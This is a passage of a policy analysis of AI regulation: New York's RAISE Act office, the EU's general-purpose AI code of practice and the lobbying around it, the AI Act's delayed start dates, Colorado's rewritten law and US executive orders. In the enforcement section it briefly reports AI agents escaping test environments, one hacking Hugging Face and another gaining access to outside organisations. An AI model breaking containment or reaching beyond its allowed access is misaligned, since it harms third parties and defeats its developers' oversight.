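The new office is the exception, and it may be the most valuable gain. It sits in the Department of Financial Services, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes as a leading cybersecurity regulator. Large developers must register with the office, pay its costs and, by default, send it quarterly summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Operating without registering costs $1,000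 a day. More importantly, the office can make rules, and the law expressly lets it consider further reporting requirements, so it could ask for more information after an incident without going back to the legislature. It cannot raise the fines, lower the revenue threshold or ban a release.

How much the office achieves will depend on its staff. Hochul announced its first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The law was due to take effect a little over three months later. In November, registration opened and Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

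### A treaty that lets each state choose

Coverage was also the main dispute at the end of talks on the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted the convention in May 2024. States that join must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, Article 3 requires each state only to "address risks" in a way consistent with the convention's purpose. Each state declares whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to those companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change its declaration later. Two member states can therefore put quite different duties on their AI developers.

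An early draft from January 2023 covered both public and private bodies. A year later, Euractiv reported that the United States was leading an attempt to exempt the private sector and that the European Commission was preparing to resist. Negotiators settled the text in mid-March 2024, so the demand had been public for at least two months. The option to choose therefore looks like the compromise that ended the dispute rather than a surprise in the final week.

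The United States took part as an observer because it is not a member of the Council of Europe. It had little formal power to block the treaty, but it could refuse to join, and an AI treaty would have mattered much less without the country where most of the leading developers are based. It signed in September 2024. The negotiators did at least require each state to state its choice in a declaration that others can read.

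## Leaving the detail to a later code of practice

The Council of Europe settled its dispute over private companies by letting each state decide later. An AI law can similarly state a duty and leave the details of how to meet it to a later document. The EU AI Act does this for the most powerful general-purpose models. Article 55 requires their developers to test the models, "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay" and keep the models secure. It does not specify which risks to look for, who should run the tests or how long a delay is undue. Those details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign.

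When detail is written into the law, elected lawmakers vote on it and it binds every company the law covers. But opponents can easily attack it while the whole law is still at risk, as they did with the audits in Spain's draft of November 2023, and changing it later takes another agreement between Parliament and Council. A later code of practice can draw on newer research, and opponents can't stop the law by blocking the code. However, it brings a second round of lobbying over a text that Parliament cannot amend.

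### Ten months of drafting

The Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to draft the code in September 2024, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and about 1,000 participants gave feedback. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) dates the drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version to 10 July 2025. That was more than two months after the Act's deadline of 2 May and only three weeks before companies' duties began on 2 August. A late document can also become a reason to postpone the law itself, as later happened with the technical standards for the Act's high-risk duties.

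The experts made the final edits to the code in private after comments ended in March. This was the last practical chance to change its wording, although the Commission and the member states still had to approve it.

The table compares the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, with the safety chapter of the final text (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The March draft was the last before the final edit, but using it as the baseline would hide the cuts made in March.

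| Provision | December 2024 draft | Final code, July 2025 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | On the core list of systemic risks | Off the core list, but companies must consider it | Cut |
| Outside evaluation before release | Needed only if the model might add new risk or the company lacks expertise | Needed unless the model closely matches a safe one or no qualified evaluator is available | Increase |
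| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | No fixed number of days | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Increase |
| Publishing safety frameworks and model reports | Yes, with redactions | Summaries, and only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Cut |
| Sending the model report to the Commission | By release | By release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases | Cut |

### The list of risks

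The December draft named five risks that every signatory had to treat as systemic: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation, loss of human oversight, and large-scale illegal discrimination. Other threats to fundamental rights, such as privacy violations, were already on a lower-priority list. Companies had to consider those but could decide that they were not systemic.

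The March draft moved discrimination to the lower list too. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report written with the German campaign group LobbyControl, explains that companies would have to check for it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities". The companies would largely judge what was foreseeable.

The final code keeps discrimination off the core list but reverses part of the March change. Besides the four remaining core risks, a signatory must list other risks that might be systemic. It must base this list on five types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, and on examples that include discrimination and privacy.

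The company can still conclude that a risk on its list is not systemic. Suppose a company finds that its new model gives lower ratings to job applicants with foreign names. It could argue that the bias does not come from the model's advanced capabilities, because older and weaker models do the same. It would then do nothing more about the bias under the safety chapter. It could not use this argument to dismiss a core risk, such as help with biological weapons.

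The developer's argument has some basis in the Act, which defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities. A small model that screens CVs can discriminate as badly as a large one. But the definition also lists harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and the final code's five types of risk follow that list almost word for word. This wording probably helped bring fundamental rights back. The definition does not mention discrimination separately, so those who wanted it on the core list had less support in the text.

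### Outside evaluation

Developers have an interest in finding their own models safe, so the experts wanted outsiders to test the models too. In notes to the December draft, they recorded the companies' objections that there were few qualified evaluators, that the tests might be unnecessary and burdensome, and that a compulsory test could turn into an approval process. Other participants wanted mandatory testing before every release. The experts limited outside evaluation to certain cases and said that companies could disagree with the results.

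The shortage of evaluators was a fair concern, but the December exemption was generous. A company could avoid outside evaluation by showing that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market. It could also rely on its own tests, and explain why, if it looked for an evaluator in good faith and found none.

In March the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, judged that the safeguards were considerably weaker overall than in the first draft, but it welcomed changes that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves from outside assessment. Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, mentions discussions during the final round about removing the outside assessment requirement, but the experts kept it in the final code.

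Under the final text, a model is exempt from outside evaluation for a given risk if it is at least as safe as a reference model. It must score no higher on relevant capability tests, and the company must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm. The company must also know the reference model's design and safeguards well, so in practice it will usually have to compare the new model with one of its own. A cheaper version of an existing model could qualify, but a new flagship that outperforms all earlier models should not.

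A company that finds no qualified evaluator may still release its model, but only if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. It must also count the missing evaluation as added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The code therefore brought back a narrower role for the independent experts that negotiators had left out of the Act, but only for companies that sign the safety chapter or use it as their standard.

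### Incident reporting

The December draft mostly repeated the Act's phrase "without undue delay" and left companies to judge urgency from the seriousness of the incident. The final code sets deadlines, counted from when a company learns that its model was involved. The company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It must report even if it only reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm, though the code allows exceptions in unusual circumstances.

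The five-day deadline covers the theft of a model's weights even if nobody gets hurt, so on this point the voluntary code is stricter than the binding laws of California and New York.

The cybersecurity deadline may be weak because the Act's definition of a serious incident does not list cybersecurity breaches. The definition covers death and harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property and the environment, and under the code, the Act's definitions take priority. A company could therefore argue that the theft of its model weights was not a serious incident until it led to one of the listed harms.

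### Who pressed for changes

Developers had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups. Corporate Europe Observatory counted fifteen US companies on the reported invitation list, nearly half the total. About 350 other organisations could not attend. Civil society groups got a workshop only after the March draft, when the organisers told them only minor changes were still possible. Google nevertheless complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers.

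Meta called the December draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper and threatened not to sign the code unless it changed significantly. Google and Microsoft sent papers to member governments asking, in identical words, for discrimination to be moved to the optional risks, and the March draft moved it. About eight current and former members of the European Parliament, including some who had negotiated the Act, then wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, to express "great concern".

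Bloomberg reported in late April that the US government had also put pressure on the Commission, sending a letter through its Mission to the EU that called the code too burdensome and pushed for a pause in implementing the Act. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, published in June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of drafting.

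The European Commission did not accept that the March changes weakened the rules, and presented them as "improvements" based on feedback to the December draft. But Virkkunen had promised in February that the code would create no "extra burden", which critics could take as support for their complaint.

### How strong the lobbying evidence is

The matching papers are good evidence that Google and Microsoft coordinated, or at least copied the same template. They also show that both companies asked for the change on discrimination before it happened, but they do not prove that the requests caused it. The experts could have reached the same result from the Act's definition of systemic risk.

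In their notes to the December draft, the experts attributed some other cuts to pressure from developers. They allowed more redactions in published reports after developers called publication overly burdensome. They also clarified that a company need not send its safety report to the Commission before releasing a model, because developers feared that an earlier deadline would look like a request for approval. These notes are better evidence of who asked for cuts than a count of workshops or anything California has published about SB 53.

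Corporate Europe Observatory's comparison of the drafts is less reliable on copyright. The group reports that a ban on infringing uses of a model became a duty to make "reasonable efforts" against infringing output. But the December draft dealt with infringing output in a separate clause, which required only "best efforts", and the new wording is closer to that clause. The change still looks like a weakening, but a smaller one than the group reports.

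The two groups also complained about the consultants who supported the drafting. One of the consultancies, Wavestone, had received a partner award from Microsoft. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the groups planned to take their complaint to the European Ombudsman in June. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and summarised comments. A biased summary could have influenced the experts, but nobody has produced an example of one.

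The groups published their report in April, so it does not cover the final text. By July the experts had restored fundamental rights as a type of risk and kept outside evaluation, which the companies had resisted. The American letter cannot explain the March cuts, because the press reported it more than a month later. The duties still began on 2 August. The companies influenced the code but did not control the outcome.

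### What a weaker code could not change

The duty in the Act still applied after a provision was cut from the code. Developers of the most powerful models had to assess risks to fundamental rights if those risks were systemic, whatever the code's core list contained. The code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signing reduces paperwork and legal uncertainty, while companies that do not sign must prove compliance in other ways.

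This also weakened the companies' main threat to walk away from the code. New York's governor could veto the RAISE Act and leave the state with no law, but a company that rejected the code would still have to comply with Article 55, with less certainty about how to do so. The threat still had some force because the experts needed signatures for the code to matter. One civil society participant thought the experts wanted to concede just enough to get the companies to sign.

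The protection was only partial, because the Commission would find it awkward to fine a company for following a code it had approved. A weak passage in the code therefore probably lowers the standard in practice. Drafters who leave detail to a later document should put the points they care about most into the law itself, at least as a list of topics that the document must cover. They should also specify what happens if the document is late or inadequate, as the Act does by allowing the Commission to set common rules instead.

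### Who signed

About two dozen companies had signed the code by the start of August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral and Aleph Alpha also signed, although France and Germany had opposed binding rules for general-purpose models largely on their behalf. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it had to show in other ways that it met the transparency and copyright duties.

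Meta refused to sign the code in July, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The second objection has some merit for outside evaluation, which Article 55 does not explicitly require. Refusing to sign did not release Meta from any duty in the Act.

CSET considered the safety chapter far more demanding than the industry's existing practice. Most of the leading American developers accepted it anyway, which suggests they valued a clear way to comply or found the requirements less burdensome than they had implied while lobbying.

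### The first enforcement

The Commission has been able to enforce the model rules since 2 August 2026. In October Virkkunen announced that the AI Office, the Commission department in charge of these rules, had sent its first formal requests for information to developers of the most advanced models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) lists the subjects as security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. The code covers outside evaluation in detail, but the Act's article on these models does not mention it, so the code already seems to influence what the Commission asks about.

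OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their AI agents broke out of test environments during the summer. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's had gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had therefore not yet tested its power to impose fines.

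The main legal dispute is whether the Act's research exemption covers the incidents. Some lawyers argue that it does because the incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said they could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 partly supports that view, because it covers risks from a model's "development" as well as its release and use. The timing could also be disputed, since OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, before the Commission could fine anyone.

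The code requires signatories to isolate their models to stop them from copying themselves to outside systems, and to manage risks during development as well as after release. But the Commission issues fines for breaches of the Act. If the research exemption covers these tests, the code's stricter wording alone will not justify a fine.

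## Setting start dates that hold

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began on schedule, but Parliament and Council postponed its duties for high-risk systems. The law postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those duties were due to begin.

An EU law enters into force soon after publication, but companies have to meet a particular duty only once it "applies", which can be years later. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, were to apply from 2 August 2026. The duties for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, were to apply a year later.

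The gap between a law's passage and its start date gives opponents who failed to stop the law a second chance. They can easily ask for a delay, because they don't have to argue against the duty itself. The duty's wording stays in the law, so a comparison of the main articles may show no cut. But the duty binds nobody until it starts, so a rule that starts in December 2027 doesn't help an applicant whom biased software rejects early that year.

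### How the EU moved its own deadline

The high-risk duties are general, and companies expected harmonised standards to turn them into technical steps. The law presumes that a company following such a standard complies. Marcelin (2026), in *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, recounts that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard came out only in October 2026, when the others were still unfinished.

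On 10 November 2025, Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) reported that the Commission's draft package on digital rules contained no delay to the AI Act. Nine days later, the Commission proposed a delay. Either officials added it very late or the draft Table.Media described was incomplete.

The proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI, then moved quickly by EU standards. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026 and Parliament approved it on 16 June, according to EPRS's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service. The Council approved it on 29 June. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* describes the publication on 24 July as coming "at the very last minute".

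The adopted text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delayed the start date for stand-alone systems by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and for AI in products by twelve months, to 2 August 2028.

Some of the effect will outlast those dates. Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. The original Act had this exemption too, but moving the start date also moved the cut-off. According to the new law's preamble, selling one unit before the date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A company that sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore still sell the same tool in 2031 without meeting the high-risk duties. Software changes often, so many tools may lose the exemption sooner, but their makers will have a reason to keep each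 change small. Only systems meant for public authorities have a fixed deadline to comply, 2 August 2030.

### Why some duties moved and others stayed

Lawmakers treated the parts of the Act very differently, which allows a comparison within one law.

| Provision | Applying before July 2026? | Waiting for standards? | Who had to act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original bans | Yes | No | Anyone, though few companies needed the banned uses | Kept |
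| Duties for general-purpose models | Yes | No, a code of practice filled the gap | Model developers | Kept |
| Staff training in AI ("AI literacy") | Yes | No | Every company supplying AI or using it at work | Softened |
| Telling people they are talking to a chatbot | No | No | Many companies | Began on time |
| High-risk duties | No | Yes | Many companies and public bodies | Delayed |
| Ban on sexual deepfake tools | New | No | Makers and users of such tools | Added, from 2 December 2026 |

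Rules seem to have been more likely to survive if they were already in force. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026), the amending law did not suspend or defer any obligation that already applied. Companies had by then paid for much of the compliance work, so they had less to gain from a delay.

But lawmakers softened the training duty even though it had applied since February 2025. Instead of ensuring that their staff understand AI well enough, companies must now "take measures to support" that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. The Commission had wanted to go further and shift the duty from companies to governments. Other rules survived even though they had not yet started. The chatbot rule began in August 2026 as planned, and so did the Commission's power to fine model developers, although the US government had pressed for a pause.

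The missing standards explain the delay better. The bans needed no technical documents, and model developers could use the code. But the missing standards cannot explain the softer training duty, and they explain only part of the high-risk delay. For instance, lawmakers also postponed the duty in Article 26 of the Act that requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. An employer can do that without a technical standard, though it may want guidance on which systems count as high-risk.

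The number of companies affected seems to explain the change to the training duty well. The duty fell on almost everyone who used AI at work, and lawmakers justified the change by the burden on smaller firms. The high-risk duties also reached far beyond AI developers, and Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks were among those pleased by the delay. But banks also had to tell customers about chatbots from August, and that duty survived. A notice on a screen costs little, so the total cost to companies may matter more than the number of companies affected.

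Public attention may well explain the deepfake ban, but nobody has measured how much attention each provision received, and unfair hiring software also affects many voters. The ban covers tools that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider can break it by selling a tool for that purpose, or by selling a general tool without reasonable safeguards when such images are a foreseeable result. Spain had proposed a new ban in the Council by early 2026. In comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026), Belgium supported the aim but did not want it to delay the omnibus.

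Bargaining may explain the ban at least as well. The high-risk duties would have started if Parliament and Council had not agreed by 2 August, so this time the people who wanted weaker rules needed a deal before the deadline. That gave the others leverage. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, called the ban "a key part of the Parliament's mandate" in Parliament's announcement of the deal. The negotiators also restored a duty that the Commission had proposed to delete, according to White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules* (2026). Companies that use the Article 6 filter to declare their own systems not high-risk must still register them in a public database. No published document shows that negotiators traded these points for the delay, so the bargaining explanation remains an inference.

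One law isn't enough evidence to tell these explanations apart, because they overlap so much. Most likely, the missing standards gave lawmakers a good reason to postpone the duties, and the cost to so many companies made them willing to do so.

### A trigger or a fixed date

The Commission had first proposed a start date that depended on readiness. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the duties would apply to stand-alone systems six months after the Commission confirmed that standards, common specifications or its own guidelines were available, and to products twelve months after. If the confirmation never came, they would apply on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

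Parliament and Council dropped the trigger and kept those two final dates. When the trilogues opened, A&O Shearman already expected fixed dates to survive (*Digital Omnibus on AI*), so the trigger probably had few defenders by then.

Under the trigger, companies would not have had to follow rules before anyone had explained them, and protections would have started sooner if the standards had been finished quickly. If the Commission had confirmed readiness on 1 October 2026, the stand-alone duties would have applied from 1 April 2027, eight months earlier than they now will.

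The trigger would have rewarded delay. Experts from companies that will have to comply help write the technical standards, and each month they lost in committee would have postponed their employers' duties by a month, up to the final date. Confirmation by the Commission would also have added a last step before the duties applied, and companies would have lobbied the Commission to find that the documents were not ready.

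In theory, a fixed date gives companies a reason to help finish the standards, because if the standards are late, companies must still comply and work out how by themselves. But the original date of 2 August 2026 was fixed, and the standards were still late. Companies that expect lawmakers to postpone again have little reason to hurry. In that case, a fixed date is worse than a trigger with a final date, because nothing limits how long the next postponement can be.

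The new law does little to make its dates believable. Its preamble tells the Commission to have the supporting documents ready in good time, "to avoid further delays", but nothing happens if it fails. The best indicator to watch is the number of standards published by mid-2027. If most are still missing, companies can make the same argument they made in 2025.

### Repair or deregulation?

The case for the delay is practical. Besides the missing standards, several governments had not yet named the authorities that would supervise companies or the bodies that would certify products. A small maker of medical software would have had to guess what the law required, pay to comply with that guess and perhaps redo the work when the standard appeared. The duties stayed largely the same. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, complained that the changes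 were "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels had only bought itself time. Her disappointment is some evidence that the omnibus left most of the substance in place.

The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) reported concerns that the changes weakened key human rights protections and put companies' interests first, amid pressure from technology companies and diplomats. An earlier edition of the European Parliament research service's briefing, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), warned that simplification could upset the fragile balance of the original negotiations. In 2023, Parliament had accepted narrower coverage and exemptions in return for duties that would take effect. Delaying some of those duties by sixteen months changes the bargain after the other side has already received those concessions.

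The Commission also invited criticism by publishing no impact assessment. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Commission, 2025) called the amendments "technical in nature" and estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million. The Commission expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the requirements and the systems they covered would stay the same. That reasoning overlooks the people those systems will judge before the new dates.

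The delay was a defensible response to a failure by the Commission, the standards bodies and national governments. The rest of the package is harder to defend as a fix for that failure. Missing standards were no reason to soften the training duty, narrow the definition of a "safety component" or move machinery from the Act's direct reach to rules for that sector. They also did not require a lasting exemption for private systems sold during the extra months, because lawmakers could have given those systems a catch-up date, as they did for systems used by public authorities.

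### Colorado's law that never started

Colorado's legislature passed a broad AI law in May 2024, due to take effect in February 2026. It covered AI used in important decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and health care. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), companies would have had to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, run risk-management programmes and assess their systems' impact. People would have gained rights to notice, correction and appeal.

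Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law "with reservations" and asked legislators to revisit it before it took effect. They failed to agree on a rewrite in 2025 and moved the start date to 30 June 2026. GovTech's *Colorado Passes Bill Amending Current AI Legislation* reported a delay of several months. The delay also meant that another legislative session would begin before the law took effect.

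In that session, legislators repealed the 2024 act before it took effect and replaced it with SB 26-189. Polis signed the bill on 14 May 2026, with a new start date of 1 January 2027, as Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) explains. The new law drops the duty of care and the yearly impact assessments. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* lists the remaining duties as transparency, disclosure and record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. EPIC, a privacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the rewrite removed many important safety and testing requirements.

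The postponement gave opponents time, but the legislature might have rewritten the law even if it had taken effect in February. Polis had wanted changes from the start. Elon Musk's company xAI also sued, with the US Justice Department's support, and on 27 April a federal magistrate judge blocked enforcement, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026).

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) connects the rewrite to wider worries about overregulation and cites the EU's delay as one sign of them. The EU deal could have had little direct influence, because negotiators reached it only a week before Polis signed the rewrite.

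### What Boeing gave for its exemption

Lawmakers can demand something in return for relaxing a deadline, as an aviation case shows. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, the US Congress passed a law in December 2020 that tightened aircraft certification. From 27 December 2022, regulators could not certify a new airliner without a modern system for alerting pilots to faults. Boeing had not yet obtained certificates for two versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, and lobbied for months to have the deadline lifted (Shepardson, 2022, *U.S. lawmakers back key Boeing 737 MAX deadline waiver*).

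Some aviation unions warned that jobs were at risk. Families of people killed in the crashes opposed the waiver, as did Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House transportation committee. Senator Maria Cantwell proposed granting it in exchange for safety improvements to the whole MAX fleet. She contrasted this with the "no-strings-attached approach that was first offered" (Claims Journal, *Lawmakers Back Key Boeing 737 MAX Certification Deadline Waiver*, 2022). Boeing said it supported her proposal. Congress attached the terms to a government funding bill a week before the deadline.

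Boeing got a permanent exemption, not just an extension. The amended statute, in govinfo's *Title 49—Transportation*, exempts aircraft whose makers applied for certification before 27 December 2020. In return, every 737 MAX needs an additional source of data on the angle at which the wing meets the air, because false readings of that angle contributed to both crashes. Pilots must also be able to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. New aircraft must have these features starting one year after the MAX 10's certification, and older MAXs may not fly without them starting three years after it. Boeing pays for them as the holder of the aircraft's certificate.

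Regulators certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). The older aircraft therefore have until October 2029 to get the safety improvements, almost seven years after Congress granted the exemption. The wait is this long because the improvements were tied to the certification, which had no set date.

The trigger had one advantage over the Commission's. Boeing had 1,555 orders waiting for the MAX 10 and badly wanted it certified, so it could not gain by delaying the event that started the clock. Companies facing the AI Act's high-risk duties had no similar reason to want the standards finished. A drafter who must use a trigger should choose an event the regulated company is eager to see, and add a final date in case it never happens.

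### Choosing dates and pricing delays

Staggered start dates protect part of a law by getting it into use before opponents can organise a delay. The EU AI Act's bans applied six months after it entered into force, and its duties for AI models applied after twelve. Colorado gave its main duties a single start date, so one short bill could postpone them all. But under a staggered schedule, the duties that start last are exposed longest to new elections and lobbying, and drafters tend to put the most expensive duties there to give companies time. If one of those duties is the main purpose of the law, drafters should look for a simpler version that can start early.

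A short gap between signing and the start date also helps. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, three months after Newsom signed it, and legislators had no regular session in between to reopen it. A short gap suits disclosure duties better than duties that require companies to redesign products.

The first duties to take effect should be ones that companies can follow without further guidance. A duty to tell applicants that software is assessing them can apply at once, while a duty to "ensure an appropriate level of accuracy" gives companies a reason to wait for a definition. Where a duty does depend on a later document, the law can include a temporary rule, so that companies still have a duty, though a rougher one, if the document is late. For example, the law could require a company to choose its own accuracy test, publish the method and results, and switch to the official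 standard within a year of its release.

Drafters can also set conditions for an extension in advance. If the main duties start late, the law might require companies to register every system they sell in the meantime and make it comply by a stated date. A later legislature can repeal this clause along with the start date, but it would then have to defend giving companies more time and asking for nothing in return. The clause would also give the rule's supporters a specific demand to bring to the talks.

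## Putting safety rules in an executive order

A US president can revoke a predecessor's executive order alone, on the first day in office, while a legislature needs a majority in each chamber to repeal a safety rule. Donald Trump revoked President Joe Biden's order on AI on his first day, 20 January 2025. Sixteen months later, his staff were drafting a new one.

### What a president can order

An executive order tells federal agencies how to use powers and money they already have. Its authority must come from the Constitution or a law Congress has passed. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the government to take over steel mills that faced a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. By the same logic, a president can tell the National Security Agency to design a test for AI models but can't create a fine for companies that refuse to take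 it. An order also can't strike down a state law, so Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws relies on lawsuits and funding conditions.

The last section of the AI order Trump signed in June 2026 lists some of these limits. Agencies must act "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations", and the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. If the NSA never built the test, for example, an outsider could not use the order to sue.

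Revoking an executive order ends its instructions but does not automatically undo what agencies have already done. A finished regulation stays in force until the agency repeals it, which normally requires a new proposal, public comment and reasons that a court can review. Signed agreements and published reports also remain.

### What was left of Biden's order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It gave federal agencies more than 100 tasks but imposed little on companies. According to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, the order had only two main categories of rules for AI and cloud companies. The best-known rule required developers training a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the Commerce Department how they were protecting the model and what their safety tests had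 found. Biden imposed this rule using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents demand information from industry for national defence.

Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office, along with dozens of Biden's other actions. Three days later he told agencies to review what they had done under the order and to suspend or rewrite anything that conflicted with his policy.

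| Part of order 14110 | What agencies had done by January 2025 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from developers of the largest models | Collected some reports and proposed a regulation, but never finished it | Ended |
| Guidance on the government's own use of AI | The White House budget office issued it in March 2024 | Replaced in April 2025, with some safeguards kept |
| Testing institute at the Commerce Department | Hired staff and signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Kept, and renamed in June 2025 |
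| Studies and technical guides | Published many of them | Many stayed in use, but the order no longer told agencies to act on them |

The Commerce Department proposed its reporting regulation in September 2024 but never finished it. If it had, Trump's officials would have needed months to repeal it. But Congress can strike down recent regulations by simple majority, and in early 2025 that included any finished since roughly the previous August. To be reasonably safe from a new president and a Congress friendly to him, the regulation had to be finished by the summer of 2024, about nine months after Biden signed the order.

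The guidance for agencies had better legal protection. A 2020 law required the budget office to issue guidance on government AI, so Trump's officials had to replace Biden's version rather than just cancel it. Their version still required agencies to have chief AI officers and to test "high-impact" systems before using them. The Defense Production Act, by contrast, only allowed a president to demand reports from developers.

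The testing institute began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before release. Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and focused it more on national security and competitiveness. It signed further testing agreements with large technology companies in May 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reports that officials were not blocking releases under these agreements, though the reviews could affect how and when models came out.

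### Why those parts lasted

The institute's agreements with companies were separate from the order, so revoking the order did not cancel them. But the agreements were voluntary, and the government could have left them if it wanted to. Having staff and a budget probably also helped the institute survive, because it is easier to rename a working office than to build one later. But staff and a budget are not enough by themselves, since in the same year the Trump administration dismantled the US Agency for International Development, which had thousands of employees and a budget of tens of billions of dollars.

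The institute's usefulness to the new government better explains why it survived. Trump's officials wanted to know what AI models could do for hackers and weapon makers, and how good China's models were. In September 2025 CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But usefulness does not explain why the reporting duty ended, since the same officials would have been interested in test results from every large developer.

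Of the order's four parts, only the reporting duty compelled companies to act. The guidance bound only the government, companies worked with the institute voluntarily, and the study imposed no obligations. Trump had campaigned on repealing a "dangerous" order that "hinders AI Innovation", and the reporting duty fitted that description best. One order is weak evidence for a general rule, but a drafter should assume that a hostile successor will drop duties on companies first.

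The order's compute threshold also outlived it, since California's SB 53 uses the same figure and a president can't revoke a state law.

### Mythos brings testing back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. The Associated Press reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell soon called in the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them about the model. Anthropic gave access only to a small group of companies and banks that could use it to repair their own systems.

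The government had no settled procedure for a model like Anthropic's Mythos, so it improvised. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the White House stopped Anthropic from letting more companies use Mythos. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable in tests by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, yet the government did not give OpenAI's plans to widen access the same scrutiny.

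Officials disagreed about what should replace this. Some wanted companies to submit models for review as a condition of government contracts, and others wanted compulsory vetting of every new model (Mitchell, 2026, *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*). Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to drug approval. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him, saying the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

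Agencies also competed over testing. The Commerce Department wanted CAISI to keep the lead, while the intelligence agencies wanted responsibility too. Kahn points out that CAISI's experts do not necessarily have the advanced hacking skills or access to classified information found elsewhere in government. The draft gave the NSA the decisive role and did not mention CAISI, although it required officials to consult NIST's director.

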